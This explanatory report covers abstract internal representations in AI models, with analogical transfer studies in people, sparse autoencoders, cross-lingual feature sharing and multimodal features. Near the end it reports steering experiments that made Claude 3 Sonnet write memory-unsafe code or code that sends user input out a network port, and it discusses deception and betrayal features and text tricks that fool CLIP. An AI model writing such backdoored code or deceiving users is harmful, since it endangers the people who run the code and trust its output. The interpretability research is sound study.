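# Abstract internal representations in large AI models and transfer to new situations

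## What makes a new situation familiar to a model

Large AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, turn their input into patterns of numbers called representations, which encode what the model has extracted from the input. The model computes its output from these representations. A representation is abstract if it stays nearly the same when the wording, language, format or medium changes but the concept does not. A model that represents two situations alike can respond to them alike, even if they have no object in common. People disagree about how far this ability extends, and one argument about the risks of AI depends on whether a system that relies on learned patterns could carry out a plan with no close precedent.

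### The tumour and the fortress

Psychologists studied what makes a new situation familiar to people long before anyone could study it in language models. Their standard case is a puzzle that Karl Duncker published in 1945. A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and cannot operate. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, and a weak ray would harm neither. A good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Few people find it; only two of Duncker's 42 subjects did, both after prompting from the experimenter.

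In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story to read first. A general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups and sends one down each road, so that they all reach the fortress at the same time. The story has no doctors, tumours or rays, but it shares a set of relations with Duncker's puzzle: a central target, a force that works only at full strength, and an obstacle to sending full strength along any one path.

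The match is imperfect because a large army would come to harm on the road, whereas a strong ray would do the harm. Gick and Holyoak point out that this difference disappears at a slightly more abstract level, where both cases amount to "a direct attack at full strength is impossible". The description has to be abstract enough to reveal the analogy but detailed enough to keep the correspondences that make it useful.

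When the experimenters suggested using the story, 76% of 47 students proposed converging rays, against 8% of 50 students who had read no story. In another experiment, students memorised three stories, supposedly for a test of recall, with the fortress story in the middle. Of those told that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 solved the radiation problem. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did, and Gick and Holyoak thought it likely that only one of those three had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so forgetting does not explain the difference. When there were no distracting stories, 43% found the answer before the hint (including two students who had it before they read the story), and 76% had found it by the end. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, later put the typical rates at about 10% with no story, 30% with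 a story but no hint, and 75% with both.

In this report, a strategy is a plan of action defined by the relations in a situation, so it can apply to quite different objects. The general and the doctor follow the same strategy. Transfer is better performance in one setting because of learning in another, as in the gap between 8% and 76%. Surface novelty is how much a situation differs from past examples in words and objects, whatever its underlying structure. The radiation problem has a great deal of surface novelty for someone who knows the fortress story.

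Holyoak and Koh classed a feature as structural if it bears causally on reaching the goal, and as surface otherwise. They varied the two separately in stories about repairing a sealed light bulb with converging beams. Replacing the laser in the story with ultrasound, which is less like an X-ray, cut unprompted solutions of the radiation problem from 51% to 26%. After a hint, the rates were nearly equal (68% and 64%). A structural change, to the reason a single strong beam would not work, cut the unprompted rate from 54% to 23%, and a gap remained after the hint (78% and 54%). At least in these small groups, surface novelty made people less likely to think of the strategy but hardly impaired their use of it.

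Practice at abstraction helps people solve new problems, within limits. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, found that students who read two analogous stories often worked out the shared scheme while describing the similarities, and that the quality of the scheme predicted how well they did on the new problem. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested the effect of comparison separately. Before any hint, 47% of students who compared two stories solved the problem, against 16% of those who read the same stories without comparing them. But when students did half an hour of unrelated work between the stories and the problem, only about 10% solved it without a hint, no better than students who had read no stories. Restoring some of the transfer after a week's delay took three stories, pointed questions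 about them and a reworded problem.

### How a model encodes a situation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, each layer takes the vector at each token position as input and adds its result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Layers also move information between positions, so the vector at the last word of the radiation problem can encode something about the whole problem, not just that word.

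Single numbers in the residual stream rarely have a plain meaning. Many researchers use the working hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a recognisable property or concept, and the activation is large along that direction when the concept is present. A space of many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a model can represent more features than it has numbers to store them in. However, the features then overlap, and researchers have to disentangle them.

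The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the company Anthropic. Let x be the residual-stream vector at one token. The encoder computes how active each feature i is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

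Here eᵢ is a learned vector, aᵢ a learned number that sets a threshold, and ReLU a function that replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ gives the direction of feature i, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

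The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes every active feature, so that training leaves most features at zero for any given token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the network could make fᵢ tiny and dᵢ long, which would give the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

The largest dictionary in the study had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, others to errors in code or to sarcasm. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary did not activate in a sample of ten million tokens. A concept missing from such a dictionary may therefore still be present in the model.

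Templeton and colleagues asked whether a concept is reliably present when its feature is active, and whether changing the feature changes what the model does. A correlation between feature and concept cannot show that the model uses the feature, because a vector may carry information that no later layer uses. Showing that requires an intervention, an experiment that changes an internal activation and observes the effect on the output. The experimenter can add a chosen vector to the activations (steering) or copy an activation from one run of the model into another (activation patching). For example, one could copy an activation from a run on the fortress story into a run on the radiation problem and see whether converging rays became a more likely answer. Even a successful intervention needs careful interpretation, since pushing a feature far beyond its normal range may produce effects that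 it never has in ordinary use.

### Inside and outside the examples

How new is a new situation? A common way to make the question exact is geometric. Treat every past example as a point x₁, x₂, …, and call a new point x an interpolation if it is a weighted average of the old ones:

x = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the examples. For two points, it is the line segment between them, and for three, it is a triangle. Anything outside the hull counts as extrapolation. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) uses this definition to predict that language models will fail catastrophically when they have to generate scientific data for settings outside the hull of their training examples. It holds that further training only enlarges the hull.

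Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, had already raised a difficulty for any such criterion. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, which shows that a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. That is already about 11 trillion for d = 100, and an ImageNet image has 150,528 dimensions. Using a trained network's internal representation instead of the pixels helped little. With only 30 of the 512 dimensions of one such representation, they found 1% of ImageNet test images inside the hull of the training images. Yet image classifiers work well on test images. If nearly all of those images lie outside the hull, being outside it cannot be what makes a model fail.

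This refutes the general rule but not *The Novelty Horizon*, whose examples are experiments with a few continuous quantities, such as voltage and temperature, where the hull is a better measure. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the high dimension is only apparent. He compressed the last hidden layer of small image classifiers to eight numbers, sometimes four, with no loss of accuracy, and almost every test image lay inside the hull in that compressed space. With 16 numbers, about half did, so he could compare images inside the hull with those outside it. Being inside made little difference, and the distance to the nearest training example better predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly.

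The two papers are compatible, because a point can be outside the hull in one description and inside it in another. For example, a problem that can be solved by converging forces can be described by two numbers, the force that the target requires and the force that one path can bear. Suppose the past cases are (100, 10), where the answer was 10 paths, and (4, 2), where it was 2, and the new case is (600, 100). Any weighted average of the past cases has a first number between 4 and 100, so the new case lies outside the hull. But if a network has learned to divide the first number by the second, the past cases become 10 and 2, and the new case becomes 6, which is inside the hull, halfway between them.

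A model may still get the wrong answer for a case inside the hull. If r is the ratio, the rule "use r paths" is right for both past cases, but so is the rule "use r + (r − 2)(r − 10)/8 paths", because the extra term is zero at r = 2 and at r = 10. At r = 6 the first rule gives 6 paths and the second gives 4. With four paths, each ray would have to carry 150 units, but each path can bear only 100. The ratio can also leave out something that matters. Holyoak and Koh imagine a radiation problem in which the doctor has only one source of rays. The ratio is still 6 and the case is well inside the hull, but the doctor can't send six rays at once.

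In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict sin(x) for x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. The error was 155.9% with x as input and 0.3% with the pair (sin x, cos x), although both versions fitted the training data equally well. The pair traces a circle, so a test value such as x = 2π gives the network the same input, (0, 1), as x = 0 did in training. The researchers chose this mapping by hand, and including sin x in the input nearly gives the network the answer. The more instructive result is that the network given the pair has an error of 99.8% when measured against a polynomial that stays within about 1% of sin(x) on the training range but departs from it outside.

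Noisy training data may not be enough to tell which of two such candidates is true. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test on n observations can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ) of picking the true candidate, whichever it is. Here ε is the typical gap between the candidates on the training range, σ is the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 observations, a gap of 0.01 and noise of 0.2, the limit is 60%, little better than guessing. The choice then has to depend on something other than the data, such as the network's architecture or what it learned in earlier training.

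This also reconciles findings that seem to conflict. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports that a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 separated those digits cleanly but left the unseen digits 5 to 9 mixed together. *Into the danger zone* (2026), however, points to a growing number of scientific applications in which trained networks generalise well much further from their training data than pessimistic guarantees imply, and uses the smoothness of the function they approximate to derive how far they can go. In both cases, generalisation depends not only on distance from the training examples but also on whether the network's internal description keeps what the new case has in common with them.

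### Simulation, or a known strategy

Arguments about what AI systems can do in unprecedented situations often use the terms "interpolation" and "understanding". In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) thinks the two sides have largely been arguing about different things. He says a system understands something to the degree that it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction. He thinks neural networks often meet this definition, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of locally reliable fragments with few principles to unite them.

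The same disagreement applies to plans that nobody has ever carried out. On one view, experience contains no record of how such a plan turns out, so a system could arrive at it only by explicit simulation, which means representing the situation, working out the consequences of many possible actions, and picking the best. A system that relies on learned patterns could not find the plan. On the opposing view, only the particulars are new. The doctor treating a tumour can use the general's old strategy, with rays in place of soldiers. Gick and Holyoak's account of the process fits this view. The solver matches a few relations, uses those matches to infer which object plays which part, and then rewrites the general's steps with the doctor's materials. This process doesn't require trying out outcomes, though a solver could do that as well.

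The human results favour the opposing view on one point. Finding the converging rays from scratch defeated more than nine people in ten, and borrowing the idea was easy for most of those who received a hint. They also show how readily borrowing fails. For a model to handle a new situation by way of a strategy it already has, four things must hold:

1. The model encodes the situation abstractly, so that its representation resembles those of past cases with the same relations.
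2. Later computations use that encoding.
3. The model selects the right strategy from all those it has learned.
4. The strategy suits the new case.

Holyoak and Koh list similar steps for human problem solvers: represent, select, map and extend. A psychologist would probably take the requirement about later computations for granted, but a neural network can meet the others and still fail this one. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on x² for x between 1 and 2 and tested them for x between 2 and 10. The function is a straight line in logarithmic coordinates. A linear fit in those coordinates had an error of 3.2%, while a neural network given the same coordinates had an error of 83.3% because it didn't use the fact that the function was linear in them.

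A model can fail in a new situation only because it lacks an abstract encoding. The same researchers tested TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, without changing its weights. Its error on the sine problem fell from 226.2% to 0.1% when they added the sine and cosine columns. Models can also learn a suitable encoding themselves. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on invented facts about two sets of entities with the same relations. The models learned to match each entity with its counterpart after their internal representations of the two sets had lined up geometrically.

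The students Gick and Holyoak tested mostly failed at selection. They had the strategy and could apply it, but they didn't think of it without a hint. A model might have the same weakness, and a prompt that names the right strategy would hide it, as the experimenter's hint did.

A system can encode, use and select strategies well and still borrow one that does not suit the case. Some of Gick and Holyoak's students read a version of the story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight in ten of them then proposed operating on the patient or inserting a tube, compared with five in ten of those who read no story, even though the problem states that an operation is impossible. Catching such a mistake requires working out what the plan would do in the case at hand. Simulation is therefore still needed even if strategies come ready-made, but less of it, because checking one plan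 takes far less work than searching for one among all possible actions.

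## How one concept is shared across languages

Translation is a simple test of abstract representation because it replaces nearly every token but keeps the meaning the same. A model could be fluent in several languages with a separate system for each, which Anthropic describes as a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running in parallel. Such a model couldn't use in one language what it learned in another. If the languages share representations, a familiar question asked in another language is new only in its wording.

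### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, completes the same prompt in English, French and Chinese. The prompt asks for the opposite of "small" and ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer.

The researchers wanted to find the circuit, the set of connected features or components that together carry out the computation. They looked for it in a stand-in for the model. The stand-in replaces the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder turns activations into a few active features from a large dictionary (30 million in this case). But it predicts what the feed-forward layers will output, and a feature at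 one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer:

m̂ₖ = bₖ + Σ Dⱼₖzⱼ, summed over all layers j ≤ k

Here zⱼ lists the activations of the features of feed-forward layer j, computed from that layer's input as in a sparse autoencoder, and m̂ₖ is the predicted output of layer k. Training sets the matrices D and the constants b. The stand-in copies the original model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between token positions, and treats them as fixed. The researchers can then compute how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the answer. They discard the weak contributions and call the result an attribution graph.

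The three graphs have the same overall structure. The input is language-specific. The word is "small", "petit" or "小", and the early layers have to combine the several tokens of the French "contraire" ("opposite"). Other early features identify the language from cues such as the quotation mark. The middle of the computation is largely shared. Features for small size are active on the word itself, features for antonyms are active at the last token, and together they activate features for largeness. The output is language-specific again, because the language features combine with the largeness features to make the English, French or Chinese word more likely.

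The graphs show that "small" and "opposite" lead to "large", but they leave out an important step in how this happens. The antonym features seem to work mainly by changing which earlier tokens the attention layers draw on, and the method doesn't capture those changes because it holds attention fixed.

The feature groups that the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, so the model encodes the question in much the same way whatever the language. Only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, which keep a feature only if it contributes appreciably to the answer. The other 10 that were active in every language had too little influence in at least one. The lower figure may understate how much the languages share, because it excludes features that fall just short of the cut-off in one language. Still, the three circuits are similar rather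 than identical, and the model shares more features across languages when encoding the question than when producing the answer.

A graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it with three interventions on Claude itself:

- **Operation.** They suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features from an English prompt. Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
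- **Operand.** On the word for "small", they replaced the size features with temperature features from the English word "hot". Claude gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- **Language.** They replaced the early features that track one language with those for another. Claude gave the same answer in the new language.

The first intervention required activations well above their normal level. The researchers raised the synonym features to six times their activation in the synonym prompt, and the answer switched at about four times. The chosen features may represent only part of the operation and need extra strength to outweigh the rest. However, the answer switched at about the same strength in all three languages. If the English features had affected the Chinese answer through a weaker, indirect route, Chinese would probably have needed a higher activation.

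This is one short prompt, and the researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So they also compared whole paragraphs with their translations, measuring the features active in both versions as a share of those active in either. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, mostly in the middle layers, and more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

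### Shared grammar

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features shared across many languages at once. They studied two models with about eight billion parameters each: Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on text that was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which Cohere built to support 23 languages. For each grammatical concept in each language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the middle layer's activations to predict, for instance, whether a French sentence contains a plural. They then found the 32 sparse-autoencoder features that most influenced each probe.

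For the same concept in different languages, the overlap between these sets reached 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature that ranked in at least two languages lowered the performance of the Llama probes to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features caused most of this drop, lowering performance to 64%.

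A translation test gives more direct evidence than the probes of what the model itself uses. While the models translated among English, French, German and Turkish, the researchers changed the value of a single multilingual feature, for example to turn the present tense into the past. This was often enough to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, and it rarely changed other grammatical properties. For some concepts, though, changing one feature was often not enough. The researchers also had to tune the strength of the change for each concept and language, and some runs produced nonsense. Features with a large effect on a probe sometimes had less effect on the text the model wrote.

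*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses subject-verb agreement as its test case and measures both whether a model predicts the verb form that suits the subject and the contrast between the singular and plural endings. Languages could share a mechanism for predicting the right form but have separate ones for the contrast between endings.

### Where the shared space comes from

The overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya, which suggests that shared grammar does not require balanced training data. But both models were trained on a lot of English, which might have served as a hub for the other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% to 20%, the point at which all five languages had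 equal shares. One further model was trained on equal parts of the other four languages and no English.

For each transcoder feature f, they computed how evenly it responded across the five languages. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of its activity that fall in each language, the score is

H(f) = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log 5

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. A feature equally active in French and German but inactive in the other three scores 0.43.

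In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, regardless of how much English was in the training data. The score followed the same pattern in the model trained without English, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A shared space can therefore form without English or any dominant language. English still has some influence. As its share of the training data grew, the overlap between its features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84%.

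The experiments by Harrasse and colleagues don't establish their claim that the shared space is an architectural property. Their four-layer models showed no such rise in the middle, but those models were also trained on much simpler texts, so it's hard to separate the effect of depth from that of the data. The shared space could also arise because every model had to fit several languages into one set of weights, which favors reuse.

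Some features are specific to one language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues found 540 such features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more of the 15 languages studied were concentrated in the early and middle layers. The search covered only features active on more than a tenth of a language's tokens, so the count leaves out any language-specific features that are active less often. Suppressing the features specific to a language made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on the others.

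### Whether models "think in English"

The claim that models think in English can mean that they translate a question into English, solve it there and translate the answer back. It can also mean something weaker, that they use shared concepts which happen to lie closer to English words than to others. Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output layer to a vector from the middle of the computation. If h is that vector, suitably normalised, and W is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, the lens computes

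p = softmax(Wh)

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied it to Llama 2 during translation between pairs of languages that did not include English. English words often had a high probability in the intermediate layers all the same, as Wendler and colleagues had reported in 2024.

Such a reading does not show that the model has translated anything. Suppose shared features for largeness add 3 points to the score of "large" and 2 points each to the French "grand" and the Chinese "大". With only these three candidates, the lens would give "large" a probability of 58% on a French prompt, even though no feature specific to English contributed. If a later layer adds 2 points to "grand" because the prompt is in French, "grand" becomes the most likely word, at 67%.

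Lindsey and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The multilingual features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to the English words, while other languages depended more on additional features for producing a particular word in a particular language. The English quotation mark promoted "large" mainly by suppressing features that would have suppressed it. They conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is the default output.

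Bayazit and colleagues compared several ways of reading the same internal states in up to 12 models. The logit lens gave much more weight to English than did a geometric method that identifies the language whose typical activations a state most resembles. The difference was greatest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, a highly multilingual model, both methods found little English. Nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly, so the comparison can't establish which method is right, but it does show that a strong English signal may come from the output layer used to read the state.

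English is not always so dominant, even in this kind of reading. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports on a model given English recordings and English prompts. Among the leading words decoded from its internal states, 52.6% were English and 38.5% Chinese, and the concept of music appeared in five languages at once. This is evidence that the model does not work only in English.

One objection to the idea of shared concepts is that no layer is free of language. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) averaged Llama 3.2 1B's vectors for each language over 400,000 European Parliament sentences, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. In the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of sentences lay closest to the average for their own language. This rules out the idea that the middle layers discard the language, but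 it is compatible with shared concepts. If each vector were the sum of a meaning vector and a fixed offset for its language, sentences would cluster by language even though the meaning vector was the same in every translation.

The shared features and the model trained without English are evidence against the idea that models generally handle other languages by translating into English. There is a stronger case that English serves as a default, at least in models that learned mostly from English. Another language can also be the default. Martins and Dunn cite earlier work on a Chinese version of Llama in which Chinese took that role. Some computations may not be shared at all. Harrasse and colleagues found that the circuits for choosing determiners, words such as "the", remained largely specific to each language.

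### Facts learned in one language

If a model shares concepts across languages, one might expect a fact learned in German to be available in Japanese. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One example is the name of the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The researchers wrote 384 questions and had each translated into the other 11 languages. They assumed that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia would also be rare in the model's training text in that language.

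Their overall score is the share of cases in which the model answers correctly both in the original language and in the language of the question. Their transfer score is the same share, but counts only the facts that the model gets right in the original language. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall score of the eight models, 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65.0%. Dividing the first by the second shows that it answered correctly for about 64% of the facts in their original language, and it failed to carry over about a third of those. Later in 2025, Piratla, Jain and colleagues measured overall scores of 51.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50.9% for GPT-5 in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*.

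Without hints, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an overall score of 34.5%. Telling it to use knowledge from other languages raised the score only to 35.3%. Naming the right language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%. When the prompt included the passage itself, in its original language, the score was 94.3%. The model could mostly understand the fact across languages but had trouble recalling it. Gick and Holyoak's students similarly failed to think of the fortress story, but a general hint was usually enough for them.

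Models also understand some languages less well than others. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) reports that every model tested gave worse answers about a supplied passage in some languages, most often because a correct answer became a partial one. For single facts, the problem may be limited to weaker models. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of Wikipedia articles, one in English and one in another language, with the answer only in the non-English article. Three open models of about eight billion parameters found the answer 12 to 18 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English. The other five, including GPT-5.5, showed little or no significant difference.

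A model can share concepts across languages and still fail to recall a fact in some of them. "Small" and "opposite" are common in every language, so training has many chances to connect each language's words to the shared features. But a dubbing actor's name may occur mostly in German, and a Japanese question has to activate the same stored association from a different spelling. Names seem to be the main obstacle. Piratla and colleagues found that leaving the names in their original form in an otherwise translated question recovered 60% to 70% of the loss in Gemini 2.0 models. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) similarly reports high recall in languages with the Latin alphabet when the answer is spelled as in English.

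Script mattered in *ECLeKTic* too. When Gemini 2.0 Pro could recall a fact in German, it could always recall it in Indonesian, an unrelated language with the same script. But it could recall in Japanese only 23.5% of the facts it could recall in Portuguese. A model does not always need to have seen a name in the language of the question, however. Piratla and colleagues describe a question about the Indian site of Pavagadh that a model answered correctly in almost every language, although they found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

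Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, looked for where recall fails inside Llama-3.2-3B. They asked about well-known facts, such as a country's main religion, and used the logit lens to track the answer through the model's layers. When recall succeeded, the English answer typically became the top prediction first, and the word in the language of the question replaced it in the last layers. In 21.7% of the failures, the correct English answer became the top prediction inside the model but the output was still wrong, while in the other 78.3% it never did.

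In the first kind of failure, the model has the answer in English but doesn't translate it into the target language, even though it can often translate the same word when asked. Lu and colleagues subtracted the model's average activation on factual questions from its average on translation prompts, then added the difference to its activations during recall. When the intermediate English answer was right, this raised the accuracy of the final answer from 39.6% to 67.7%. With a second vector to strengthen retrieval, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points across the languages. Much of the missing knowledge must therefore have been in the weights already.

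Because features overlap, shared and language-specific directions can also interfere with each other. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) compared the directions that encode facts on a topic in English with those that encode another language. Recall in that language was generally lower when the two interfered more. The strength of this correlation varied, and it doesn't establish that interference caused the lower recall.

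Piratla and colleagues propose instead that the model often has the right answer in the second language, but with lower confidence. On their account, the model gives each candidate answer a score, and a change of language shrinks all the scores by the same factor. Suppose the correct answer scores 4 and nine wrong ones score 0, so the model answers correctly 86% of the time. If the scores are halved, the correct answer is still the most likely, but the model gives it only 45% of the time. Sampling several answers and taking the most common would usually recover the correct one.

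To test this, the researchers drew ten answers to each question and combined them. The combined answers in the two languages became more similar, and for about 90% of the *ECLeKTic* questions they were indistinguishable by the researchers' measure. That 90% is a share of all questions, including those with no gap to begin with, so it doesn't mean that uncertainty explains 90% of the gap. The most likely answer can also be wrong. When asked what year the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded (1992), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave years that averaged 1991.7 under normal random sampling, but always gave 1986 when the randomness was turned off.

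This account and that of Lu and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. An answer that never ranks first inside a small model may still have a fair probability, and the experiments used very different models. Neither account covers facts a model never learned. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) isolates such facts by looking for regional questions on which 23 models did no better than chance in either English or the local language.

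The language of a question can determine which information a model uses, even when the model has information in both languages. Ki and colleagues altered the English articles to contradict the originals and gave the models both versions. The models tended to follow the article in the question's language, so they answered the same question differently in English and Korean. Further training to counter this tendency reduced the difference by up to 61.5%.

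## Features that cross images, code, mathematics and abstract description

A photograph of a bridge has no words in common with a sentence about the bridge, and an argument written as a Python function follows a different grammar from the same argument in English. If a model uses one representation for all of these forms, it can recognise a familiar situation across much larger surface differences than those between two languages. However, such a broad representation might also cover things that the model needs to tell apart.

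### Pictures and words in one neuron

In 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a vision system that learns by matching pictures with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined its neurons, the individual units of the network. One responded to pictures of spiders, to pictures of the written word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or shown as a person in costume. Neuroscientists had earlier found a similar neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

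CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but the researchers found no neuron for San Francisco. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in some more complex pattern. Templeton and colleagues later found a San Francisco feature of this kind in a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

CLIP's abstractions also made it easy to fool. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod when the apple had a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it. The technology news site The Decoder reports that it mistook a dog for a pizza when the word "pizza" was in the picture. OpenAI calls such errors "fallacies of abstraction". Treating a word and the object it names alike helps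 CLIP match pictures with captions, but CLIP has to tell them apart to identify the object in a picture. Other neurons merged concepts in more harmful ways, such as one for the Middle East that was associated with terrorism.

CLIP learned from pictures and text together, but a network can also connect the two afterwards. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes a transformer that had learned only from text. Once researchers attached a visual input, some of its neurons responded to particular image features and made related words more likely as the next token. The paper compares this with people who gain sight through surgery, who can't immediately recognise by sight what they know by touch but learn to do so within days.

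### Concrete and abstract in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet on text alone, yet many of the features also responded to images. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge activated the same feature as a written description of it. Some features respond strongly to almost any image, so to find those specific to the photograph, the researchers had to discard the ones that also responded to a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The result shows that Claude uses this feature's direction to represent the bridge in both text and pictures. It doesn't show that a model can learn to process images from text alone, because Claude itself accepts images.

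Some features respond both to instances of a concept and to discussion of it. One responded to code with security vulnerabilities, text about them, and pictures of people bypassing security measures. Another responded to discussions of software backdoors and to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

These features also influenced the code Claude wrote. When the researchers raised the unsafe-code feature to five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory. Raising the backdoor feature made Claude write a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it.

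A feature's name is only a hypothesis about what it represents, and the work on the code-error feature shows how researchers can test that hypothesis. They first saw the feature respond to a Python function with the typo "rihgt" for "right". It also responded to the same typo in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It did not respond to "rihgt" in walking directions, so it wasn't a general detector of misspellings. It also responded to errors with no misspelling, such as division by zero or a program that asserts 1 = 2. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of code errors, though probably not all.

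They then steered it in both directions:

- **Raised to three times its maximum, on correct code.** Claude produced an error message for an error that did not exist.
- **Set to minus five times its maximum, on the misspelled function.** Claude gave the result that the function would have returned without the mistake.
- **The same negative setting, with the prompt for another line of code added.** Claude rewrote the function with the spelling corrected.

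The last result depended on the details of the prompt, and all three settings lie far outside the feature's normal range. Still, the results show that the feature not only responds to errors but can also affect whether Claude treats a program as broken. Among the code features the researchers examined, it was the only concrete example they had found that spanned many programming languages. Some features for Python carried over to the related language Java but not to the more distant Haskell.

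Another feature responded to functions that perform addition, whatever their names. It responded to the name "bar" when the program defined "bar" as addition, but not when it defined it as multiplication. It also responded when "bar" called a second function that did the adding. When the researchers forced the feature on for a function that multiplies, Claude said that the function returned the sum of 1 and 2 and gave the answer as 3. Tracking an operation regardless of its name is a small example of the kind of abstraction that a strategy requires.

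The dictionaries also contain features for deception, secrecy, biding one's time and betrayal. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Even an honest model would probably represent betrayal if it was trained on many stories about it. The breadth of the features makes the problem worse, because the activation of a feature that responds both to deception and to talk of deception can't by itself distinguish a model that is deceiving someone from one that is summarising a spy novel.

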